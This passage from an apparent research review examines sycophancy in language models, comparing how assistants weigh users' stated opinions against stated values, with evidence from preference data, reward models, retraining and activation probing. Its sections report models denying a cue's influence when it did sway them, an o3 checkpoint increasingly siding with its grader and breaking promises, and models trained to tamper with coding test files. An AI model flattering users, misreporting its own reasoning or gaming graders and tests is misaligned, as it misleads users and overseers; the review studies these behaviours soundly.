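Blandfort and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek afterwards whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of backfires, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that the cue had affected its choice. A model's own account is therefore poor evidence of how it used a preference, and so are the acknowledgements of patients' values that Basu collected.

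Defaults still mattered a great deal on the dilemmas. When a model's default choice already matched the named value, it kept that choice 96% of the time. When the default conflicted with the value, the cue changed the choice only 25% of the time. This gap is at least as wide as the one Han and colleagues found between matched and conflicting requests. The study gives no equivalent figures for triage or BBQ, so it can't show whether naming a group overturns a conflicting default more often than naming a value does. The results do suggest that a model can respond to a value cue in a fairly ordinary way and still usually keep a default that conflicts with it.

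On the dilemmas, models with stronger defaults were easier to push away from the default than further toward it, with a correlation of −0.36. The correlation was similar on BBQ (−0.37) but positive on triage (+0.26). The dilemma and BBQ results do not fit the expectation that models resist user values most where they have a strong preference of their own.

The finding for the dilemmas is fragile. In another analysis in the same paper, the relationship between default preference and ease of steering is only 0.07, which is not statistically significant. The method itself may also create a negative correlation. It subtracts the same baseline from the results for both cues, so if chance makes a model's default look stronger than it is, the model will also look easier to push away from it. The safest reading is that strong defaults did not make models unusually resistant.

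Reasoning reduced the user's influence most on triage, where models decided whose lives to save. There, it reduced the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by 65% on average, compared with only 5% to 26% on BBQ. On the dilemmas, reasoning did not clearly reduce the average effect of the cues.

The audit weakens the case for an asymmetry, but it did not test both kinds of cue on the same dilemma, so we don't know how the same models would have responded to "I would prefer to play the match." The value cue also states a preference about one decision, whereas the café owner's "honesty above comfort" is meant to apply generally. And the models only had to answer "A" or "B", which is easier than writing a reply that delivers bad news.

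### When the user and the assistant favour different values

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user keeps pressing a value over a ten-turn conversation. Three open models (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B) acted as the assistant, and Gemma 4 played the user. The ten scenarios covered two trade-offs from Schwartz's theory of values: self-direction against security, and universalism against power. In one scenario, a user with a stable job is considering more independent work with a less predictable income.

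The researchers steered the assistant toward one side of the trade-off, either with a system prompt or by changing its internal activity. They instructed the simulated user to press for the same side or the opposite one. In other conversations, they left the assistant unsteered, and the user either pressed for a value or didn't.

To measure which value the assistant was expressing, they used a *linear probe*. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations, and a linear probe is a simple formula that estimates some property of the text from them:

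$$s = Wh + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at the end of the assistant's latest reply, and $s$ contains ten scores, one for each of Schwartz's values. The probe learned $W$ and $b$ from about 67,000 short texts already labeled for values. Liscio and colleagues put the scores on a common scale and subtracted the score for one side of the trade-off from the score for the other. In the job scenario, a positive result means the assistant leans toward self-direction, and a negative result means it leans toward security.

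The probe's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.84, which means that, given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, it gives the first a higher score about 83% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe's scores for how strongly a text expressed power had a correlation of only 0.24 to 0.30 with the labels, compared with about 0.75 for security. Nobody checked its scores against human readings of these conversations. The activations also reflect everything said so far, so a user who talks constantly about security might change the score even if the assistant's own position stays the same.

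Without any steering, all three assistants leaned toward self-direction and universalism, though two leaned only slightly toward universalism. When only the user pressed for a value, the assistant generally moved toward the user's side. On average, this changed the lean from universalism to power, but not from self-direction to security, where the default lean was stronger. Qwen and the smaller Llama hardly resisted the user's values, since also steering the assistant toward the user's side added little to the shift that the user alone produced.

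When the user and the steering favoured opposite sides, the side that matched the model's default prevailed in 39 of 48 combinations of model, trade-off, steering method and direction. It made little difference whether the user or the steering was on that side. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias determines which side prevails. In the terms of the worked example, two pushes of similar size would cancel out and leave the default advantage in place. A model could therefore give the user's value substantial weight and still favour its default side.

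The balance also changed during the conversation. When Qwen's system prompt favoured self-direction and the user pressed for security, its score started at 2.1 in favour of self-direction, then fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onward. A test of only the first reply would have missed most of the user's influence.

The smaller Llama drifted differently. When the system prompt and the user both favoured power, it moved toward power for three or four turns and then drifted back. By the seventh turn it was leaning toward universalism, which nobody had argued for. Scores varied widely between scenarios, so the exact turn means little, but a model that had adopted the user's priorities should not lose them while the user is still pressing for them. Changing the models' internal activity produced less drift, but in some directions it made their text too repetitive to use.

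The simulated users never stated a value framework. One said that a guaranteed salary gave them "a huge sense of security" and asked how to tell whether their savings were sufficient. A good answer has to discuss savings and emergencies, which the probe may well score as security, so some of the movement toward the user probably comes from the assistant simply answering the question. The users also mixed values with opinions about the decision, so the experiment can't show which had more influence.

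### Inferring a value from past choices

People's choices often reveal values they never state. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect the value behind a series of choices or a more superficial pattern. Each model read about a user's earlier choices between two AI tools and predicted the next one.

In one example, the user repeatedly chooses a legal assistant that avoids causing harm and sends frequent updates. The rejected assistant focuses on correcting past errors and rarely interrupts. The user might care about avoiding harm or might simply like frequent updates, since both explanations fit every choice. The final question separates them by offering one assistant that avoids harm but rarely interrupts and another that corrects past errors and sends frequent updates.

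Random guessing would select the option with the user's apparent value 50% of the time. The nine models tested chose it only 30% of the time on average, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1-mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They usually followed the surface feature instead, such as formal or informal language. Giving them 40 past choices instead of five made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

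Following the surface feature isn't necessarily a mistake. The past choices support a preference for that feature and a preference for the underlying value equally, and a feature such as frequent updates is easier to spot in a description than a value such as concern about harm. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable, and they did not give people the same task for comparison.

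A follow-up experiment removed most of the ambiguity by telling the models to follow the user's underlying value, without naming it, whenever it conflicted with shallow preferences. The rate at which they did so rose only from 30% to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they focused on surface features in their explanations.

Models did much better when the prompt stated which of two values the user preferred. They picked the option that fitted that value 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people given the same task. The descriptions of the options did not name the values, so the models still had to match the stated value to an option. They could evidently do that well, which means their main difficulty was identifying a value from examples.

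The comparison between 30% and 95% exaggerates the benefit of naming the value, because the test with named values included no history of choices pointing toward the wrong option. But Blandfort and colleagues found a similar contrast. On triage, the cue with the largest effect was three examples in which the same group always won, which moved choices by 21 points. On the dilemmas, where the examples shared only a value, examples and role-play moved choices by less than five points on average, judging from the overall figures, while a single sentence naming the value moved them much more.

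These results support part of the measurement explanation. A model can look much less responsive to a user's value when it has to infer that value than when the test states it. But the results don't show that inference accounts for the whole asymmetry. The small models in RobotValues were told which norm to prioritise and still usually failed to prioritise it when it conflicted with their default.

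The ability explanation looks weaker for simple requests like the café owner's, because the owner names the value and the remaining step resembles the one that models completed correctly 95% of the time. But Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to predict what somebody else would choose, which did not test the models' own priorities. An assistant might know that the owner would want the frank reply and still write the gentle one. The study's models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at identifying values from examples.

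### A matched experiment

None of these studies gives a model the same question once with an opinion and once with a value, keeping everything else equal. The café plan could provide such a test.

To keep the stakes equal, every conversation would contain the same café plan that leaves out wages and the same lease, which the owner intends to sign on Friday. The assistant would choose between two replies written by the researchers. The frank reply would open with the missing wages, while the gentle one would open with the café's good location and mention the wages at the end. Both would be accurate, so the assistant could choose either without lying or breaking an obvious safety rule.

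The owner's message would then include one of four sentences.

| | The model has to infer the reply | The sentence names the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | "I think wages matter more than location." | "I think wages matter more than location, so open with the wages." |
| Value | "I value honesty above comfort." | "I value honesty above comfort, so open with the wages." |

Each sentence would also have a reversed version that favours the gentle reply, such as "I value comfort above honesty." The opinion is milder than "my plan is excellent" so that the model has about as much to work out from the opinion as from the value. Another condition would contain only the instruction "Open with the wages", to show how much of the effect in the right-hand column is ordinary instruction-following.

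An opinion and a value can be worded similarly, yet one may be harder to interpret. Before testing any model, the researchers would show the sentences to people and ask which reply each one calls for. They would keep only the pairs in which people interpret the opinion and the value equally quickly and with equal agreement. They would also ask the model the same question in a separate conversation, to check whether it understands the sentences.

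The experiment would measure how much these sentences change the log-odds of each reply, relative to conversations without them. This removes the default advantage. The experiment would need dozens of plans with different flaws, because a result from one café plan might depend on its details. It would also need cases where the model is frank by default, so that "comfort above honesty" is sometimes the target that conflicts with the default.

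Suppose the model sends the frank reply 18% of the time by default, as in the worked example. With the values of $a$ and $v$ used there, the approval explanation predicts that the opinion would raise this to 50% and the value only to 25%. The measurement explanation predicts equal effects for the opinion and the value within each column. If the ability explanation is right, the value should have a smaller effect than the opinion only in the left-hand column, and mainly in models that can't identify the fitting reply. The imitation explanation predicts that any gap should already exist before preference training, which could be tested by running the experiment on checkpoints from before that stage.

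In a second version, the assistant would write its own reply, and judges who had not seen the owner's sentence would rate how prominently the reply mentions the wages. Later in the same conversation, the owner would ask for help with a letter to an investor about a bad month, without repeating "honesty above comfort". If the assistant mentions the loss in the first line more often than in conversations where the owner never stated a value, it is applying the owner's priority to a new case.

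## Evidence from preference data, reward models and retraining

The approval explanation is that training gives a larger reward for agreeing with a stated opinion ($a$) than for following a stated value ($v$). Researchers can look for both rewards in raters' comparisons, in the reward models trained on those comparisons, and in assistants retrained on altered data. So far they have measured $a$ much more often than $v$.

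### What raters preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, carried out the founding analysis. They sampled 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then predicted the raters' choices from these features:

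$$P(\text{raters prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

For each feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A shows it more, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if both show it equally. The weight $\alpha_i$ is how much the feature changes the log-odds that raters prefer a reply, with the other features held equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset.

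Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters chose. Raters also favoured truthful replies. But no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so a reply that matched the user's views would win at most about 56% of otherwise equal comparisons. That puts the weight $a$ at no more than about 0.24, compared with 1.5 in the worked example. The true figure is probably higher, because errors in GPT-4's labels and a statistical method that pulls weights toward zero both lower the estimate. Under strong optimisation ($\beta = 0.1$), even a weight of 0.24 would raise an assistant's rate of agreement from 50% to 92%.

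The regression provides much less evidence about $v$, because its feature combines the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. If the café owner calls the plan excellent but asks for honesty above comfort, GPT-4 could count praise as matching the user because it fits the owner's belief, or frankness because it fits the owner's preference. The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement therefore can't show that they reward it more than fidelity to stated values.

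It also doesn't show whether the agreement was a mistake. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, addressed this by classifying the user's claims as well as the replies. A judge model graded 41,783 examples from three preference datasets, scoring each reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The table shows how often the preferred reply was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

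| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, it won 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These figures don't control for reply quality, but they are close to the regression estimates.

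Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because raters liked replies that agreed with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. They add that a model trained on many valid claims might still learn a broader lesson, that agreeing with users is rewarded. But voters on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from competing models, favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture a range of values, showed a slight preference for correcting such claims. The size and even the sign of $a$ evidently depend on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge.

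The same analysis contains a hint about $v$. Raters preferred validating replies more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement, so they apparently considered what kind of reply the user wanted. Assistants showed a similar pattern in a separate test of 14 models, where the rate of unwarranted agreement was 34% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when they seemed open to it. Some of this gap may arise because the judge considered users' openness when deciding whether agreement was appropriate. Still, openness seems to have had an effect, and although it is not a ranking of values, "I'm happy to be told I'm wrong" is fairly close to "I value honesty above comfort".

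### What optimisation did with the reward

Sharma and colleagues also tested how optimizing a model's replies for high scores from the reward model used to train Claude 2 affects sycophancy. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes N replies and the one with the highest score is kept. Choosing among up to 32 replies made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to go along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. As Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed, however, the model repeated more of the users' mistakes about poems, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether users said they liked them.

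The two methods started from different models, which may explain the contrast. Best-of-N is also unusually sensitive to the very best replies, as Shapira and colleagues show. Let $U$ be the share of the model's replies that score no higher than a given reply. Best-of-N multiplies that reply's probability by

$$N\,U^{N-1}$$

Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 samples makes a top-scoring reply 32 times as likely, a reply at the 90th percentile only 1.2 times as likely, and a median reply extremely unlikely. If the few highest-scoring replies are corrections, this selection will reduce sycophancy even when the reward model favours agreement on average.

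Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, and Claude 2's reward model did not.

One of their comparisons bears directly on $v$. Before each conversation, they added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The reward model then selected less sycophantic replies than it had without the exchange, even though it hadn't been retrained. So as early as 2023, a user's stated priority could change what a reward model rewarded. But raters already like truthfulness, and a request to put comfort first might have had less effect.

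Raters may also reward replies that agree with the user because they can't tell that the replies are wrong. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared corrections with persuasive replies that endorsed the misconception. The reward model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so part of that figure comes from the reward model favoring detail. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors seem to come more from failing to spot falsehoods than from wanting flattery.

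Developers can replace human raters with AI judges that score replies against a written rubric, but the rubric can introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy in the prompt. The rubric for "user-centricity" still rewarded replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation", and the one for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

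They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, against each rubric and against an opposite rubric that played the value down. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. This is the pattern to expect if optimisation amplifies a small bias in the reward. However, these 20 values were favourable cases for the test. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

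The user-centricity rubric suggests how $a$ could rise while $v$ stays low. Someone who wants an assistant to serve its users may write that it should respect their views, because views are easier to put in a rubric than the priorities of users the writer has never met. A judge following the rubric would reward praise for the café plan, whatever the owner had said about honesty.

Removing the bias toward agreement would not fix the resistance to user value frameworks. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is a penalty on agreeing replies. The penalty counteracts $a$ but adds nothing to $v$. An assistant trained with it might flatter the café owner less, but it would get no additional reward for following an owner who asked for comfort above honesty.

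### Do models mistake opinions for instructions?

Agreement can also grow without any preference training. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the questions about politics, philosophy and language-processing research that Perez and colleagues had introduced. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters raised agreement with the user by 19.8 percentage points, and increasing it to 540 billion added another 10.0. Instruction tuning raised agreement by 26.0 points in the smallest model. These models are old, but the results still count against the view that reward models are the only source of sycophancy.

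Wei and colleagues also showed the instruction-tuned models 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to agree with the sum, the models tended to switch to agreeing. In the published example, the user is also a professor of mathematics, so some of the switching may be deference to an expert.

They suggest that instruction-tuning data doesn't separate opinions from instructions, so a model trained to do what users say may treat "I agree with this claim" as a request to agree. But such a model should also follow stated values, since "I value honesty above comfort" is at least as close to an instruction as "my plan is excellent".

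There is some evidence that instruction tuning makes models respond more to both user opinions and user value frameworks. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to ask models to express one of 15 values, such as honesty or curiosity, while writing about political issues. The pretrained version of OLMo 2, an open model, expressed the requested value in 1.6% of its texts, no more often than without the request. The instruction-tuned version did so in 25.5%, and the final version, after further training, in 53.8%.

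That last increase is some evidence against the approval explanation, which predicts that later training will raise $v$ only a little. It doesn't refute the explanation, because mentioning honesty in an essay about cryptocurrency is much easier than delivering bad news to someone who hoped for praise. But it shows that ordinary assistant training can make a model far more responsive to a named value, at least in what it writes about.

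The confusion theory could still explain the asymmetry if one instruction were harder to follow than the other. For a model that took both sentences as instructions, calling the plan excellent would be easier than working out what honesty requires. But this doesn't fit the small vision-language models in RobotValues, which usually failed to follow even an explicit instruction when it conflicted with their default. An opinion mistaken for an instruction should not affect a model more than a real instruction does. The theory also fits poorly with recent frontier models, which follow a textbook's false claim more often than a user's, even though the textbook's claim isn't a request. Those models seem to treat a stated opinion as information about the answer and give it too much weight.

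To reduce sycophancy, Wei and colleagues trained models on examples in which the user's opinion had nothing to do with the right answer. They turned 17 public language datasets into true and false statements, such as "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each statement. A thousand steps of further training reduced agreement on the opinion questions by 4.7 to 10.0 points. It also brought the larger models close to perfect accuracy on the false sums, although the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every false sum.

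The method worked well only after the researchers removed statements that the model got wrong even when the prompt contained no opinion. If a model can't identify the correct answer, it can't learn that the answer is independent of the opinion, because the examples only show that users are right about half the time.

This remedy might also make models less responsive to users' stated values. In the training examples, everything users say about themselves, including their name, age, university and opinion, is irrelevant to the correct answer. A model could learn from this to discount users' opinions about facts, or to ignore whatever users say about themselves. The second lesson would reduce sycophancy but also make the model less likely to act on "I value honesty above comfort". Wei and colleagues did not test for this, but adding a few value requests to the evaluation would be an easy way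 to check.

### Reward models that know the user's values

If raters' comparisons rarely contain value frameworks, a reward model may never learn to score replies by them. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability directly by giving six reward models a user's profile and two replies, then counting how often each model gave the higher score to the reply the user should prefer. Two of the six were conventional trained reward models, and the other four were general language models acting as judges, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

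The profiles came from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, family and politics. Each profile contained roughly 200 statements about the user's values and four about their preferred style, such as short or long answers and a warm or cold tone. The replies took different sides on questions such as whether family is important, and GPT-4o rewrote them in 16 styles.

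The best model chose correctly 42% of the time with no information about the user and about 75% of the time with the full profile. Accuracy rose above 99% with only the facts that mattered for the question.

The 99% figure is inflated because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1, given the relevant facts, picked the right reply every time. This removed the cases where a value's implications were unclear, so the figure shows that strong models can apply a value when its link to the reply is obvious. The filter probably raised the 75% figure too, since it removed hard cases from every condition. The gap of about 25 points is on the same set of questions, so it must come from having to find the relevant facts among 200 others.

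Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a similar pattern in assistants, which matched users better when the prompt named only the relevant values. Both results favour the ability explanation for users with long profiles. The café owner's case differs because one short sentence contains everything the reward model needs. If training included many such conversations, a capable reward model could probably score them correctly, and $v$ would rise.

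The study also had reward models choose between a reply that took the user's side in the wrong style and one that took the opposing side in the user's preferred style. When the prompt didn't say whether values or style mattered more, the models chose the reply in the preferred style more often, by 33 percentage points on average. They still favoured style when the profile contained four value statements and four style statements, so the number of value statements can't explain the result.

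This is good evidence for one premise of the approval explanation, that visible features of a reply earn reward more easily than fidelity to what the user cares about. An assistant trained with such a reward model might learn to give the café owner short, blunt sentences while still praising the plan. But matching a user's preferred style is different from agreeing with the user, and Ghate and colleagues did not compare values with stated opinions. When given no profile, the reward models generally scored longer, more formal and colder replies higher, which also complicates the usual view that they favor kindness.

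The reward models also leaned toward secular values, but they were only one or two points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones. In RobotValues, the difference between matched and conflicting targets was around 50 points. Choosing between two finished replies may be easier than overriding a default while deciding what to do. If so, a reward model might be able to reward conflicting values even though the assistant it trains rarely follows them.

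Assistants that receive a user's profile don't necessarily use it well either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages in which an invented user made a claim, and added a one-paragraph profile of that user to some of the messages. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and the increase in individual models ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect of the user's own profile fell to 3.9 points when a long conversation about science and coding separated it from the message.

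Kelley and Riedl, by contrast, found no consistent rise in sycophancy on factual questions when they added personas. Their personas were random combinations of traits, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit the person in the profile. A profile may therefore increase agreement mainly when the user's claim fits the person it describes. That would be a problem for value frameworks, because users who describe their values may be helping the model predict which opinions to echo.

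### Training a model toward one value

Training can also raise a model's fidelity to values. Besides prompting models, Arora and colleagues trained eight open models toward each of their 15 values. They pooled four public preference datasets, had a language model label the values expressed in every reply, and kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed the target value. If raters had preferred the other reply, they reversed the preference. They then trained the models on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization.

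For models that were already assistants, this preference training had little effect by itself, and prompting for the value worked far better. The final version of OLMo 2 expressed the target value in 2.7% of its texts before training and 3.9% after. A prompt alone raised the share to 53.8%, and training and prompting together raised it to 56.4%.

The combined treatment also made the models use more empathetic language and validate users more, whatever the target value, including honesty and open-mindedness. Training toward one value also led models to express others. Those trained toward honesty often expressed respect and transparency, and those trained toward justice expressed fairness.

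A likely reason is that the training pairs share a style. Empathy was by far the most common of the 15 values in the four datasets, so replies that express honesty or fairness may often be warm as well, and a model trained to prefer them would learn to be warm too. Training models on randomly chosen pairs from the same datasets would show how much of the increase depends on the target values. The prompt may also cause some of the increase, since the reported results come from models that had both the training and the prompt.

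A model can also use validating language without agreeing with a user's mistake. Some of the models trained toward honesty did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Such a model might tell the café owner that opening a business takes courage and then explain that this one will lose money. Cheng and colleagues found that training toward honesty or responsibility made models less likely to tell both sides of a dispute that they were not at fault. Training in a value can therefore make a model sound more sycophantic while making its verdicts less so, and a study must measure both to detect this.

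None of this training teaches a model to follow the values of whoever is asking. Training toward honesty favors honest answers for every user, including one who would prefer comfort, so it changes the model's default priorities and leaves $v$ largely unchanged. Retraining on ratings that take each user's stated framework into account would still be the direct test of the approval explanation. The RobotValues fine-tuning came closest, but it used correct answers instead of ratings.

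### Does the model aim at its grader's approval?

A model could learn all of this as habit, or it could be working out what its judges want. The closest test is the experiment on OpenAI's o3, in which two sets of invented documents about what a grader rewards changed how often the model broke a promise. The log-odds of breaking it differed between the two sets by 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one.

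The design has to rule out an innocent explanation. Suppose the documents say only that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python. If the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. So each set of documents also describes a second party with the opposite preference, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers a feature and the other party prefers its opposite. A second copy trains on the reverse. If the first copy's output shows the feature at a rate $p_1$ and the second copy's at a rate $p_2$, the measure is

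$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

which is the difference between the two copies in log-odds. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

It would have been much simpler for the researchers to put the grader's preferences in the prompt, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote its code the way users were said to prefer. Frontier models may also have suspected a test in the experiment where they agreed with a user's false belief equally often whether or not the user would see the answer, because that experiment described the audience in the prompt. This is a reason to be cautious about its result.

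Besides honesty, Højmark and colleagues tested three harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. At four points in o3's training, they tested what the model did when the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against all three. When the documents set users against leadership or the law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over training. Training had made the model more sensitive to its grader in particular, rather than more eager to please in general.

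Further evidence comes from two models supplied by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both had been trained to pass coding tests by any means and had learned to tamper with the test files. In the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader on list comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss-120b model had absorbed the training more thoroughly.

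A model like the late o3 checkpoint could show both behaviours. It would agree with the café owner if it expected the grader to reward agreement, and it would follow "honesty above comfort" only if it expected the grader to check. The user's approval would matter only as evidence that the grader would approve.

That is an extrapolation from a rather different case. The checkpoints had no safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader in the documents is an automated code scorer, which has little in common with a person choosing the nicer of two replies. All the evidence about change over time comes from one training run. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the method took a lot of adjustment to work and models didn't always recall the documents on more complicated tasks.

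The method is also least reliable at detecting a desire to please users, which is what a study of sycophancy would most need it to detect. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It did so for the copies trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership, but it showed the copy trained to please users siding slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the copy, which had learned its role less thoroughly and started from a model that already leaned toward graders. They note that it had still moved toward users. Even so, the method might miss a chat assistant's desire to please the user.

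## Evidence from inside the models

When an assistant praises the café plan, its reply doesn't show whether it missed the unpaid wages or detected them and praised the plan anyway. If an assistant stays gentle after the owner asks for honesty above comfort, the request may no longer be present in its computation, or it may be present without changing the reply. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by measuring and changing the network's internal activity.

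### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. For each token, a layer takes the list of activations from the layer below, adds its own contribution and passes the result on. Part of that contribution comes from *attention heads*, small components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The final layer's activations determine the next token.

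A *direction* is a pattern of increases and decreases across the activations. Researchers often find one by averaging the activations over replies that agree with the user and subtracting the average over replies that don't. A probe, such as the one Liscio and colleagues used to score values during conversations, can measure how strongly the pattern appears in new text.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can add or remove a direction while the model is writing, or copy activations from one prompt's run into another's, which is called *patching*. If the reply changes, the altered activations affect the reply.

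### Does the model work out its own answer first?

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from different families multiple-choice exam questions, each with a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average, the figure mentioned earlier, and the rates for individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Whether users called themselves beginners or experts changed a model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. Three of the models (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) had no assistant training, so preference training can't explain why they agreed.

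To find where the shift happens, Wang and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with a *logit lens*. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. If $l_x$ is the raw score for option $x$ at some layer, and $l_{\min}$ and $l_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among the four options, their measure is

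$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}$$

so the least favoured option gets 0 and the most favoured gets 1. With no opinion in the prompt, Llama developed a preference for the correct answer at around layers 16 to 19 of 32. With an opinion, its preference shifted toward the user's answer over the same layers.

Wang and colleagues' measurements show that Llama never developed a strong preference for the correct answer when the prompt contained an opinion. The researchers describe the opinion as overriding learned knowledge, but it seems to have stopped the model from settling on its own answer rather than overturned one it had already reached.

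In a patching test for causation, copying Llama's activations from the opinion-free prompt into the run with the opinion reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. Both swaps were made at layer 32, where the answer is almost fixed. The result confirms that the final activations determine the answer, but it gives little evidence about where the preference formed.

Their explanation for the weak effect of expertise is also doubtful. They found that the average activations for beginners and experts were very similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), and concluded that models don't represent expertise. But Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found that a probe could tell different personas apart perfectly even though the similarities between their activations were about 0.99.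 A small, consistent difference can be hard to see when most of the activity reflects shared content. The models may therefore represent a user's expertise without using it.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) offers better evidence that models register a user's mistake. Pandey ranked attention heads in twelve open models by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and separately, using different questions, by how much it differed between users with right and wrong opinions. In the median model, 67% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads apparently help the model resist a wrong opinion.

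The evidence is weaker for some of the other models. Qwen3-8B judged isolated statements correctly 50% of the time both before and after the intervention, which is no better than guessing, so its unchanged accuracy is uninformative. In the 70-billion-parameter models, switching off the heads did not have the same effect, which Pandey attributes to other components performing the same function. Pandey's results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a model can contain a signal that a statement is wrong, such as "Sydney is Australia's capital", without being about to give the correct answer, "Canberra".

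Pandey also compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same pretrained base but newer assistant training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% to 3.5%, but 51 of the 72 top heads were still shared, compared with 57 in the older model. A smaller model showed substantial overlap before any assistant training. Models therefore seem to acquire the error signal in pretraining, and later training affects how much it influences the reply. This fits the approval explanation, because a reward for agreement could weaken the signal's influence, but it also fits the imitation explanation.

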